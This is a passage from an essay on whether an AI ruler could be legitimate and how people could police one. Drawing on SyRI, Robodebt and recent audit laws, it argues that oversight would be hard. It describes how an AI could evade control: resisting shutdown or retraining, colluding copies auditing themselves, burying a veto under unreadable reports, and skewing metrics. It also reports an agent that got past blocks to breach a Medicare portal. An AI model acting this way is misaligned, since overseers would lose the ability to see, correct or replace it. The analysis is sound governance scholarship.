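Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that Danaher oversimplifies the link between opacity and illegitimacy. When a minister raises a speed limit and refuses to say why, the refusal matters because she owes the public an explanation and people have a right to one. On Volkov's account, opacity takes away legitimacy only by leading to breaches of duties and rights like these. But an algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties. If it doesn't, the illegitimacy of opaque ministers doesn't show that opaque machines are illegitimate too.

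Volkov and Danaher disagree less than it first appears. Volkov concludes only that opponents of rule by algorithm need new arguments, not that such rule would be legitimate. Both can say that the secretive minister has done something wrong, but they differ over why people need to understand public decisions. Danaher thinks a procedure that people can't understand is defective whoever or whatever runs it, while Volkov thinks it is defective only if somebody has failed in a duty.

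In most real cases this makes little practical difference, because a human authority is responsible for what the machine does. A parliament that buys software to set speed limits still owes drivers an explanation, even though the software has no such duty. Albania's Constitutional Court took much the same view of Diella.

Volkov's objection matters most for an AI ruler, which has no parliament behind it, but even there it doesn't help the AI's case much. A rockslide that closes a road owes drivers no explanation and violates nobody's rights, but it also has no authority, so a driver who climbs over it disobeys no one. An AI ruler would claim that people ought to obey it. It isn't a legitimate ruler unless it can have a right to obedience, and if a machine can have that right, it is hard to see why it couldn't also have duties to the people who obey. Volkov might answer that legitimacy belongs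 to the whole arrangement, including the people who set it up, but those people do have duties to the public.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) focuses on perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a body has the right to decide. It argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary without a justification people can understand. If an AI's decisions looked arbitrary to the public, people might stop obeying them, even if philosophers could find no duty that the AI had broken.

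### Voting for a ruler that nobody can remove

Consent might supply the missing right. The accountant may run her neighbour's finances if he asks her to, so a country might give an AI the right to rule by voting for it. Suppose the country holds a fair referendum and 60% vote yes.

If 60% of voters chose an AI ruler in a referendum, the other 40% wouldn't have consented. The losers of an ordinary election haven't consented to the winner either, but they can vote again at the next one. After this referendum nobody would have a vote that counted, so even the 60% couldn't reverse their decision.

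The vote would also bind people who were too young to take part or not yet born. Suppose that everyone lives for exactly 60 years after becoming an adult, that there are equally many adults of every age, and that support for the AI is the same at all ages. Each year a sixtieth of the original voters die and new adults replace them, so the share of adults who voted for the AI falls by one percentage point a year, from 60% at the start to 50% after ten years and zero after 60. The new adults might be happy with the AI, but if they weren't, their objections would have no effect.

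Creating an AI ruler would take away later generations' power to choose, including how to respond to everything else they inherit. One can object that every generation makes decisions that later ones can't undo, such as flooding a valley for a dam or burying nuclear waste, and that constitutions bind people who never voted for them. But later generations can still decide how to respond to the dam or the waste, and they can usually amend a constitution. Germany's forbids certain amendments, but the principles it protects include democracy, so the ban mostly preserves later Germans' power to choose.

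In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should generally let people make their own choices, even bad ones, out of respect for their freedom. He made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery. The man uses his freedom to give up all later use of it, so respect for freedom can't be a reason to enforce the sale. A referendum to hand government permanently to an AI has a similar problem. Its authority comes from people's right to govern themselves, which can't justify ending that right for good. Unlike the man in Mill's example, the voters would also be giving away other people's freedom.

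Still, people often have good reasons to limit their own future choices. Odysseus had his crew bind him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and the crew untied him once the ship was past. Voters who know that they are short-sighted might similarly want an AI that they can't overrule whenever petrol prices rise. A country could give an AI a ten-year mandate over speed limits and then decide whether to renew it. A majority could legitimately authorise that, provided the mandate respected people's basic rights. It couldn't authorise an AI ruler in the same way, because nobody would still have the power to decide on a renewal.

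Approval may need renewing more often than every ten years, because voters in a referendum would be approving the AI as it was on polling day, and the system would change after that. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that legislatures are badly placed to foresee how a decision-making system will evolve, so whoever uses one should have to justify it again in its particular setting.

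Renewing an AI ruler's authority could also become a formality if people kept the legal right to refuse but were no longer willing to use it. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), legitimate authority depends on people authorising it conditionally, as they do in elections. If everybody believed that an AI was superintelligent, hardly anyone would feel qualified to contest its judgement, and conditional approval would turn into blind deference.

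### The kind master

Even if all these doubts proved groundless and the AI treated everyone well, the philosopher Philip Pettit would still object. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily with a person's choices, whether or not they use it. A slave whose kind master lets him go wherever he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Rost notes that, by this standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates people who cannot effectively contest what it does.

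Power of this kind can benefit the people under it, but Pamuk argues that "empowering subjection is still subjection". Pamuk imagines that the state considers a child at risk and an algorithm tells the parents what they must do to keep the child, such as clean the house, give up alcohol or move home. If the advice is correct, following it lets them keep their child. But they can't question it, and with so much at stake they can hardly ignore it, so the state also gains power over how they live.

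A defender of AI rule might reply that a machine isn't like a master. Much of what is bad about being a slave is having to keep the master in a good mood, and the risk that a crueller heir will take his place. An AI needn't have moods or heirs. If engineers could make it as unlikely to turn cruel as a good bridge is to collapse, people could depend on it as they depend on bridges, without being anyone's slaves.

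This reply has some force. If there were practically no chance that the AI would harm anyone, and nobody had to flatter it, its subjects would be much better off than the slave. But unlike a bridge, the AI would decide what people may do. It would settle questions on which they reasonably disagree, such as whether children's safety should count for more than motorcyclists', and people who thought it had chosen wrongly could do nothing about it, however kindly it treated them. Pettit's remedy for the power of the state is for citizens to share control over it equally. Under majority rule the losing side still has its share, whereas under an AI ruler nobody has any. The comparison with a bridge also assumes that people could know how the AI would behave once it was in power. Engineers can test a bridge with heavy lorries before they open it, and close it if they find a crack.

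## Why an all-powerful AI ruler would be hard to police

Engineers can close a cracked bridge because the bridge doesn't command the road crews, write the inspection reports or decide what counts as a crack. An AI ruler would do the equivalent of all three. Policing a ruler means keeping it within limits, whether it is dishonest or merely wrong, and it takes four things:

1. People can see what the ruler does.
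2. They can judge it by an agreed standard.
3. They can impose a cost on it for breaking that standard.
4. They can replace it.

Human governments often fall short on all four. But suppose a transport minister takes a haulage firm's money to raise the speed limit outside a school. People who don't take orders from her can respond. A journalist can uncover the payment, a court can apply the law on bribery, the police can arrest her, and the prime minister can replace her.

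### Seeing what the ruler does

If an AI ruler raised the speed limit near a school, people would want to know whether more children were getting hurt. They would need hospital and crash records, which would be held on computers the ruler runs. The ruler could make the figures fall without falsifying anything, by counting an injury as serious only after a week in hospital, even if just as many children were being hurt. Parents at the school would notice the ambulances, but nobody can watch the effects of a tax system in the same way.

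Even if an AI ruler kept complete and honest records, people might not be able to understand them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that citizens can question human officials, whereas AI decisions may be too complex for people to review. Reviewing them might then require more AI.

The speed of an AI's decisions also makes them hard to check. The program that sets speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 picks a limit for each of 67 sets of signs every 30 seconds, or almost 193,000 choices a day. Checking each choice for one minute would take about 400 full-time inspectors.

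When there are many decisions to review, inspectors usually check a sample, which works well for finding common faults. But if one decision in 10,000 is an abuse, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 9.5% chance of including an abuse. An AI ruler that supplied the files could also choose which ones the inspectors saw.

Even a company that checks its own AI can be slow to detect what it has done. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, but the company learned of it only in August and told the government in September. At the time, AI companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. An AI ruler would likewise be able to decide whether to disclose any of its actions.

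### Judging it by an agreed standard

When parliament gives an AI a mandate to halve serious injuries in ten years, everyone can judge the AI by that target. If injuries fall by only a tenth, the AI has failed, and it can't change that by deciding that injuries matter less.

An AI ruler could justify a decision by changing the weights used to judge it. In the invented example of the school road, counting an injury as equal to 4,000 driving hours instead of 6,000 makes 50 km/h the right answer. Parents would object that the new weight is wrong, but no court or parliament would have the authority to settle the dispute.

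A written constitution could set a standard, for example by banning speed limits above 30 km/h near schools, but somebody would still have to interpret "near". With no human authority above the AI, its interpretation would be final, and it could decide that the ban ends at the school fence.

### When a penalty deters

A ruler might still behave well if misconduct cost it enough. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel Prize lecture, says that enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. For a ruler that simply weighs gains against losses, this gives a condition:

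$$p \times F > G$$

Here $G$ is what the ruler gains by breaking a rule, $F$ is the penalty and $p$ is the chance of detection. Suppose the gain is 100 and the penalty is 500. A 30% chance of detection makes the expected penalty 150, which deters the ruler. A 10% chance makes it only 50, so the ruler still gains by breaking the rule. The chance of detection must exceed 20% to deter the ruler, so the inspectors who checked 1,000 files and had a 9.5% chance of finding an abuse wouldn't deter it.

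This assumes that detection always leads to the penalty. If the enforcers act only some of the time, the condition becomes

$$p \times e \times F > G$$

where $e$ is the chance that they act on what they know. If they act half the time, the chance of detection has to be above 40%. If they act a fifth of the time or less, even certain detection isn't enough.

A ruler that controls the penalty $F$ can set it to zero. The expected penalty is then zero even if the whole country sees every abuse, so detection won't deter the ruler. Openness alone therefore can't restrain a ruler if the police and the army obey it.

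### Replacing it

Voters can remove a minister, even one who feels no shame and has broken no law, so replacement is the last protection when penalties fail. To replace an AI ruler, people would need legal authority, physical control of the machines it runs on, and something to put in its place.

To switch off an all-powerful AI ruler, people would need the legal authority to do so, access to its data centres, and a way to govern without it. By definition, they would lack the authority, and the AI would command the guards at the data centres. The ability to govern without the AI could disappear even if the AI did nothing to resist. If a country hasn't trained a traffic engineer for twenty years, nobody will know how to run the traffic signals after the AI is switched off. This is an extreme case of what Wuttke and colleagues call dependency.

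### Does an AI have anything to lose?

The deterrence condition assumes that the ruler is self-interested, which may not be true of an AI. A prison can't hold software, and shame works only on someone who cares what others think. If a ruler runs as 10,000 copies, deleting one may not harm it.

An AI with an objective can have something to lose from being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death. If it aims to keep injuries as low as possible and expects its replacement to do worse, being switched off is a loss by its own measure. People can use this as a threat, but they can't choose how strong the threat is, because an AI that expects its replacement to do equally well loses nothing. Expecting a worse replacement also gives the AI a reason to prevent the switch-off.

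Other systems may not weigh gains and penalties at all. A language model might just act on habits it learned in training, in which case threats would not deter it. Developers can change those habits by retraining the model, which nobody can do to a dictator, but this advantage lasts only while someone other than the AI controls the training. An AI ruler could refuse to be retrained, or run the training itself in a way that preserved its habits.

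### Who guards the guardians?

Anyone appointed to watch the ruler would also have to be watched. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem in his sixth satire when he asked, "Sed quis custodiet ipsos custodes?" ("But who will guard the guards themselves?"). He was mocking husbands who kept their wives under guard but had no reason to trust the guards either.

Hobbes used the same regress to argue that a sovereign must be above the law. He wrote in *Leviathan* that putting the law over the sovereign also puts a judge over him with the power to punish him, "which is to make a new sovereign". The new sovereign would need a judge as well, and so on without end.

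On this view, nobody can police an AI ruler without ending its rule. If a court could punish it and overturn its decisions, the court would have the final say and the AI would be working under a mandate. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that every country needs somebody in the position Hobbes describes.

Hurwicz argues that the regress is possible but not inevitable. He imagines three guards, where the first watches a treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Three guards are enough if each one's watching keeps another honest. Democracies contain rough circles of this kind, in which no one is above everyone else. Courts can rule against ministers, ministers answer to parliament, voters choose parliament, and the same courts protect the vote.

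He gives several other reasons for thinking that enforcement can work, and each of them looks weaker under an AI ruler.

| What can stop the regress, according to Hurwicz | His example | Under an AI ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Physical devices | Spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park the wrong way | The ruler decides where the spikes go and can order their removal |
| Honest people with power, whom he calls "intervenors" | Judges who sincerely apply the constitution | The ruler can overrule or replace them |
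| Voters | Citizens who throw out supervisors for tolerating corrupt officials | Nobody can vote the ruler out |
| Ambition | Officials who expose a bribery ring because it helps their careers | The ruler decides who gets promoted |

Ambitious officials can expose corruption even if they aren't good people. In one case, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who did the same with theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting operation, which helped their careers and protected them from blame. The scheme was broken up only because someone outside it stood to gain from the arrests. Under an AI ruler, officials might still help their careers by exposing corrupt colleagues, but not by exposing the ruler.

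### When the guards are copies

An AI ruler might offer to police itself, with one copy setting speed limits, a second auditing the first and a third auditing the second. This looks like Hurwicz's circle, in which guardians watch one another, and it would be cheap and fast enough to check every speed limit it sets on Interstate 24.

Suppose each guard has a 10% chance of having a fault that lets abuses through. If three guards develop their faults independently, the chance that all of them are faulty is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they are copies and the fault lies in the system they share, the chance is still 10%, so the second and third guards add no protection against it.

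Using three different systems as guards would help less than hoped if they had learned from much the same text. Suppose the three are independent except for a 2% chance of a flaw that they all share. The chance that all three are faulty is then about 2.1%, nearly all of it due to the shared flaw. That is over twenty times the chance for fully independent guards.

A second copy of a language model can catch an error that the first made by chance, but not one caused by a bias they share. If the system gives too little weight to children's injuries, the auditing copy will too, and it will approve the limit.

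Copies that saw an abuse might also have no reason to report it. Human guards often report each other because they are rivals, like the officials in the sting operation, but copies with the same objective work toward the same outcome. If breaking a rule serves that objective, the copy on guard has as much reason to allow it as the other copy has to do it. They may not even need to communicate, because each can predict the other's actions from what it would do itself. A copy instructed to look for faults might be stricter, but an AI ruler would write those instructions.

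### Why dictators need other people

Most human dictators are less powerful than they look, even when they control the courts, the newspapers and the prisons. A dictator can't personally arrest a thousand protesters. He needs soldiers, police officers, clerks and tax collectors, and any of them may refuse, work slowly or warn the victims.

Suppose a president wants to cancel an election and needs 200 officers to carry out the plan. If each officer, independently, has a 2% chance of refusing and alerting others, the chance that none of them does so is under 2%. If five technicians and a large number of obedient machines can do the same work, the chance that no human objects is about 90%. Real officers don't decide independently. Fear of being the only one to refuse can keep them all in line, but a few defections can also quickly become a mutiny.

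Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove one check on seizing power, which is the need to persuade many people to help. A leader who controlled enough AI workers, including military ones, could use them instead.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the check on a ruler's power could disappear without a coup. They say people keep the state working for them both explicitly, such as by voting, and implicitly, because states have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative to function. They suggest the implicit way may be more important. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues say investment in education contributed substantially to the move from autocracy to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan two generations later.

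They describe three forms of dependence that AI could weaken:

- Taxes. Governments that live mainly on oil money tend to be less answerable to their citizens, because they don't need to tax them. Profits from AI could have the same effect everywhere.
- Security. A government can't mistreat its soldiers and police too badly, or they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces needn't have families in the crowd, and AI surveillance might stop a protest before it started.
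- Law. Judges and officials use their discretion when they apply the rules. If AI drafted the laws, interpreted them and decided the cases, people might lose that protection and find the law itself hard to follow.

A country in this position might still hold elections, and might even have less crime and better public services. Its politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push states in this direction, because a government that insisted on human soldiers and administrators could fall behind one that didn't.

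Large bureaucracies escaped ordinary people's control long before AI. But unlike an AI ruler, a bureaucracy made of people has to keep at least those people fed and willing to work.

People would not lose all their leverage over an AI ruler at once. Without capable robots, it would need people to repair power lines and replace broken chips, so electricians could threaten to strike. But a strike could also endanger hospital patients if hospitals ran on the same electricity and AI, and electricians would lose this leverage once machines could do the repairs.

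### Would people let this happen?

Critics of the gradual account doubt that people would stand by while they lost their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as if it set society on a single course, where each change makes the next loss of control more likely and meets little resistance. He expects conflict and organised opposition, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology itself does. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

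Possible public resistance is a good reason to doubt that rule by AI is inevitable. The many people who told the Global Dialogues that an AI should never make the rules might well vote, strike or march against it. But strikes and marches have worked partly because governments needed the people taking part, and AI might remove that need. Opponents therefore have much more power before an AI takes over than after.

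*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, suggests that the remedies for much of this disempowerment are political, since humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That may be true, but only if those powers still have an effect, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Under an AI ruler, humans would lose even the formal power to change who governs by voting.

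The essay *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes a stronger case for handing over some control. It argues that aligned AI, which reliably pursues what people want it to, could be much better than selfish or incompetent decision-makers, that refusing to use it could be a grave mistake, and that using it might even give people more effective control over their circumstances. For example, a council has more control over road injuries if its AI shows it the likely results of ten different speed limits than if it has to guess.

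The essay also argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond, whereas the danger of a coup may become obvious only when it is too late to resist. People would understand gradual disempowerment better once it had begun, and could use powerful AI to help them deal with it. This is a fair argument for trying things out, but only while people can still reverse what they have tried. A country can learn from letting an AI run its traffic for five years and then change course, but if it installs an AI ruler, it may be unable to act on what it learns.

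People who want to seize power with AI might have a reason to hesitate. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI, and couldn't easily use humans to control it at the same time. A dictator who replaces 10,000 soldiers with machines no longer has to fear a mutiny by soldiers, but he depends completely on the machines. If they have aims of their own, he may have made it very easy for them to take over from him.

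### If the AI wants nothing for itself

Hurwicz recalls that in Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon thinks it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Supporters of an AI ruler can make a similar argument with more confidence, because a machine has no use for personal wealth or jobs for relatives. If its designers did their work well, its gain from abusing power, $G$, would be zero and no penalty would be necessary.

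A government run by machines with no personal motives would need fewer anti-corruption investigators, and its ruler wouldn't jail a journalist out of wounded pride. But the ruler could still have the wrong aims or make mistakes, and the people who set its objective would have motives of their own.

An AI ruler whose only aim was to reduce road deaths might favour traffic that frightened children off the road. It would not be hiding anything or enriching itself. If parents asked for a different objective, it could judge the request by its current one, calculate that the change would lead to more deaths, and refuse.

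Giving the AI a better objective might not remove the problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI concerned with human welfare, with no misaligned final goal, could still find it rational to weaken human authority. Suppose an AI proposes 50 road schemes a year, a council rejects five of them, and the AI expects each rejection to cause two injuries, or ten a year in total. The AI could reduce the number of rejections by sending the council 3,000-page reports that nobody has time to read. It would count this as a gain in welfare, even though the council would no longer be able to use the veto it formally held.

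The paper compares the result to the "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" power that the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville feared. Such a ruler would look after its subjects while keeping them like children. This would be domination in Pettit's sense even if the ruler governed well.

An AI could reduce the harm from vetoes in a better way, by explaining its schemes so clearly that the council rejects fewer good ones. Concern for welfare doesn't by itself determine which way the AI would choose. Someone outside the AI has to be able to tell whether the council approves schemes because it has been persuaded or because it has given up reading them.

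An AI ruler could also do harm by mistake, without any bad motive. Robodebt's formula produced false debts for years. Even a benevolent ruler could rely on a faulty sensor or misread a hospital's records, and the people affected would need a way to find the error and get it corrected. Shame and prison are no use against an honest mistake, but people would still need to be able to see the mistake, judge it and replace the system.

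The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal doesn't seem to have had a selfish motive either. Its task was to research medical spending. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its models "took actions we did not intend" while trying to look up answers. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had run into blocks and found a way around them. Getting past a block can help an agent complete its task, whatever the task is.

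The people behind the AI may be the most familiar part of the problem. Someone chooses its objective, its training data and the tests it must pass before it takes office, and that person may want to get rich. Davidson and colleagues warn of secret loyalties, in which an AI appears to serve everyone but is built to serve one person. Such a system could refuse every bribe and pass every check for greed, yet still award contracts to a company its builder favours.

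Finally, people would need a way to know that the AI had no selfish or mistaken aims. Its designers could publish their tests, but an AI that behaves well in a test may behave differently once it commands an army, and nobody can safely give it an army to find out. If people discovered such aims after it took power, they would need all four of the things that an AI ruler makes difficult.

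## What limits on an AI ruler could achieve

To police an AI ruler, people must be able to see what it does, judge it by an agreed standard, penalise it and replace it. Six limits might restore some of these abilities. The table applies each limit to an AI that distributes a country's food.

| Limit | How it would work for food | What it mainly restores |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Parliament decides who gets a ration and sets a minimum; the AI plans the deliveries | Judging |
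| Power split among independently built systems | One company's system plans deliveries, and another's must approve them | Seeing, and partly replacing |
| Outside audit | Inspectors from outside the food system compare its records with what reached the villages | Seeing |
| Appeal to a human court | A judge can put a family back on the ration list or strike down the rule that removed it | Judging and penalising |
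| Authority that expires | The AI's authority ends after four years unless parliament votes to renew it | Replacing |
| Human control of budget and armed force | Parliament votes the money each year, and people command the police and army | Penalising and replacing |

### A mandate that people can check

A mandate to "feed the country well" is too vague for anyone to prove that the AI has broken it. If the mandate is to deliver at least 10 kg of grain a month to every registered person, a village can check whether the AI has complied by weighing its deliveries.

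Limiting an AI system's authority doesn't necessarily waste its abilities. On Interstate 24, speed signs had a 70 mph maximum, but they still showed nearly all of the program's chosen speeds unchanged.

A minimum ration is harder to define than a maximum speed. The AI could meet the 10 kg target with damp grain, or by leaving the sacks at a depot a day's walk from the village. Parliament can add rules about quality and distance, but only for problems it has thought of. A famine would also put Parliament under pressure to widen the AI's mandate quickly, and it might never narrow the mandate again.

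AI systems with narrow mandates can also cause harm in combination. Suppose separate systems handle food, housing, benefits and school places, and all but the food system use the ration list to identify who is poor. A family wrongly removed from the list could then lose its flat as well as its rations, even though each system had kept to its mandate. Somebody has to be responsible for the combined effect.

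### Splitting power among several systems

If one system plans deliveries and another has to approve them, the second can catch a fault in the first before it affects the villages. The country can also replace the first system more easily, because it can use the second to run deliveries.

The protection depends on the systems having different faults. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students separately write 27 versions of the same program, then tested them on a million cases. The versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. These were small programs, and a second version still caught many of the first one's errors. But AI systems that have learned from much the same text may well share faults too.

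Somebody must also decide what happens when the systems disagree. If the planner orders 40 lorries north and the checker blocks the order, the grain stays in the warehouse. A third AI could cast the deciding vote, but then the AIs would together hold all the power a single AI ruler would have held. If a human official decides instead, the systems are working under human authority.

### What outside auditors can do now

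An auditor of the food system would have to check its records against the food delivered. If the records show that a village got 400 sacks, she would need to go and count them. She would also need a standard to compare the results with, and someone who will act on her report.

Governments are only starting to arrange outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord commits each company to controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all.

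The accord is voluntary and states no consequence for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding". As Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the government has not appointed a common auditor or set a single method of testing, so two companies could both pass an audit without meeting the same standard.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. It is too early to say whether the audits will find problems, or what a company will do if a problem is expensive to fix.

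Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, it is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers. The audits start on 1 January 2028 and apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. The public will get a redacted summary, while the state's emergency agency and attorney general will get the full report.

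The auditors will check whether a company follows its own published safety framework. The law lists what the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, but the company writes the framework and so partly sets the standard for its own audit. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* reports that the auditors must have suitable expertise and no financial conflicts of interest.

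Developers will also have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that these incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. This would improve on OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach, which the company reported to the Australian government weeks after learning of it.

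The fines are small for companies of this size. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. By the deterrence condition, a first fine can't deter a breach worth more than $1 million to the company, even if the state is certain to detect it and act. Bad publicity might cost much more. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI endorsed the law. This may mean that large developers don't expect it to cost them much, or that they prefer one clear rule to many unclear ones.

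Audits also depend on other arrangements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that third-party audits and other central requirements in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules rely on prerequisites that the proposal doesn't state. An agreed way of testing models is surely one of them, but the companies that signed the accord have only promised to meet and work on standards.

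Both the accord and the Illinois law govern companies, not an AI in office. If a ministry used an audited model to cut a village's rations, neither would give the villagers a way to get them restored. An AI ruler could also accept an auditor's findings without changing anything in response.

### The court that stopped SyRI

In February 2020, a Dutch court stopped the government from using a welfare-fraud system whose workings the judges had never seen. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie ("system risk indication"), looked for people who might be cheating on benefits, allowances or taxes. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked:

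1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax office, asked the minister of social affairs for an analysis, usually of a single neighbourhood.
2. Software linked their files on the residents. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them.
3. A risk model gave points for each warning sign. The less likely the sign was to occur, the more points it earned.
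4. Analysts looked at everyone who scored above a cutoff and removed false hits.
5. The minister issued a risk report on each person who remained, marking them as worth investigating. It could stay on file for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

Officials couldn't punish anyone on the basis of a risk report alone, so SyRI formally only assisted them.

#### Who sued

A coalition took the state to court in March 2018. Its members included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the campaign groups Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten and Privacy First, an association defending the privacy of psychotherapists' clients, and a national council representing people who use the benefits system. Two well-known authors, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, also sued, and the trade union federation FNV joined the case. Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on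 extreme poverty, sent the court a brief, according to IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*.

The judges ruled the claims by the authors and the client council inadmissible, but let the other organisations sue on behalf of the people whose interests they represent. This mattered because most people with a risk report would not have known they had anything to complain about.

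#### What the judges could and couldn't see

The judges could read the law, including its list of data categories. The state also told them that the model consisted of risk indicators, links between data and a cutoff, and gave examples of warning signs, such as a benefit claimant whose savings had risen sharply within a year, or someone with several lock-up garages who had registered a number of vehicles in a short time.

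The state did not show the judges the model, the full list of indicators, the tests said to have validated the model or the data used in any project. It argued that people might change their behaviour if they knew what SyRI looked for. It also insisted that SyRI was a simple decision tree that didn't learn from data. The judges said they couldn't check this. They assumed the description was accurate at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed a system that did learn.

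#### Why the state lost

The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with it for reasons such as the country's economic wellbeing, but only if the interference is necessary and proportionate.

The judges accepted part of the state's case. The state estimated welfare fraud alone at between half a billion and a billion euros, and the judges agreed that this was a good enough reason to link files. They also didn't object to risk profiles in principle.

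The government lost because the law did too little to protect the people whose data SyRI used. Someone who received a risk report could hardly defend herself against it without knowing how the model worked. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and nobody outside could check whether the model was picking people out because they were poor or had an immigrant background. Analysts checked for false hits, but this didn't solve the problem because how they made the final selection was also secret.

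No one independent reviewed projects beforehand to decide whether they needed so much data. An advisory group looked at each request, but its advice wasn't binding and its members came from agencies that wanted to catch fraud. The judges concluded that the law was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

The court could reach this decision without understanding the model because it required the state to show that people had enough protection, and the state couldn't do so while keeping the model secret. A court could treat an opaque AI the same way, by putting the burden of proving that it is safe on whoever runs it.

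#### What the ruling changed

The articles that authorised SyRI lost their binding effect, and the state had to pay €3,250.51 in costs. The judges refused to order the state to reveal the model. The ruling restored people's ability to judge the system and impose consequences on the government, but they still couldn't see how the system worked. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that in April the government announced it wouldn't appeal, though the responsible minister still wanted to explore risk models in social security.

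The lawsuit led some cities, including Rotterdam, to stop using SyRI in 2019, before the ruling, according to Privacy First. The Dutch employment agency began to review its own fraud systems after the ruling.

But similar profiling continued. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes how journalists learned of a project in Overvecht, a poor neighbourhood, through a freedom of information request to the city of Utrecht. They then found that agencies had picked out dozens of poor neighbourhoods across the country in the same way. The documents listed warning signs such as being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. Legal experts, including members of the coalition that had sued, told the journalists that this was a slightly adapted form of SyRI.

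The coalition had an interest in seeing it that way. The court had also left in place a more general article that lets agencies share data to fight fraud, so some of the later work may have been legal. Even so, the government kept profiling poor neighbourhoods after the ruling, and journalists were the ones who discovered it. The minister of social affairs then promised an external review.

A later law is narrower in one respect. It allows four existing partnerships to process data together to fight organised crime and money laundering, and it took effect on 1 March 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The coalition had opposed the bill, calling it "Super SyRI" in Privacy First's *SyRI coalition exhorts cabinet*.

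#### Could a court do the same to an AI ruler?

The SyRI case was more powerful than the individual appeals against Robodebt because its claimants challenged the law itself, while the appeals left Robodebt's formula in use. A court supervising a food system would need the power to strike down its rules as well as correct single decisions.

An appeal would also have to be quick. The SyRI case took nearly two years from the summons to the judgment, and a family can't wait that long for rice. A simple remedy is to keep delivering the ration until a judge has ruled, although some people would then appeal just to gain time.

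The ruling worked only because a human government accepted it. The judges had no soldiers and fined nobody. Ministers obeyed, at least formally, because ignoring a court would have lost them support in parliament and among voters. An AI ruler wouldn't need that support, so it could ignore such a ruling.

### Votes, money and soldiers

If an AI's authority has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to renew it. Without one, opponents would need a majority to end it, so the authority would continue even if parliament were split exactly in half. With an expiry date, the same split would let it lapse.

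Legislatures have long used this method to control armies. After 1689 the English parliament authorised military discipline only for short periods, usually a year, so the Crown had to keep asking it for consent. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Both legislatures have nearly always voted to continue. That may be because armies behaved better when they needed consent, but it also shows how easily renewal can become routine.

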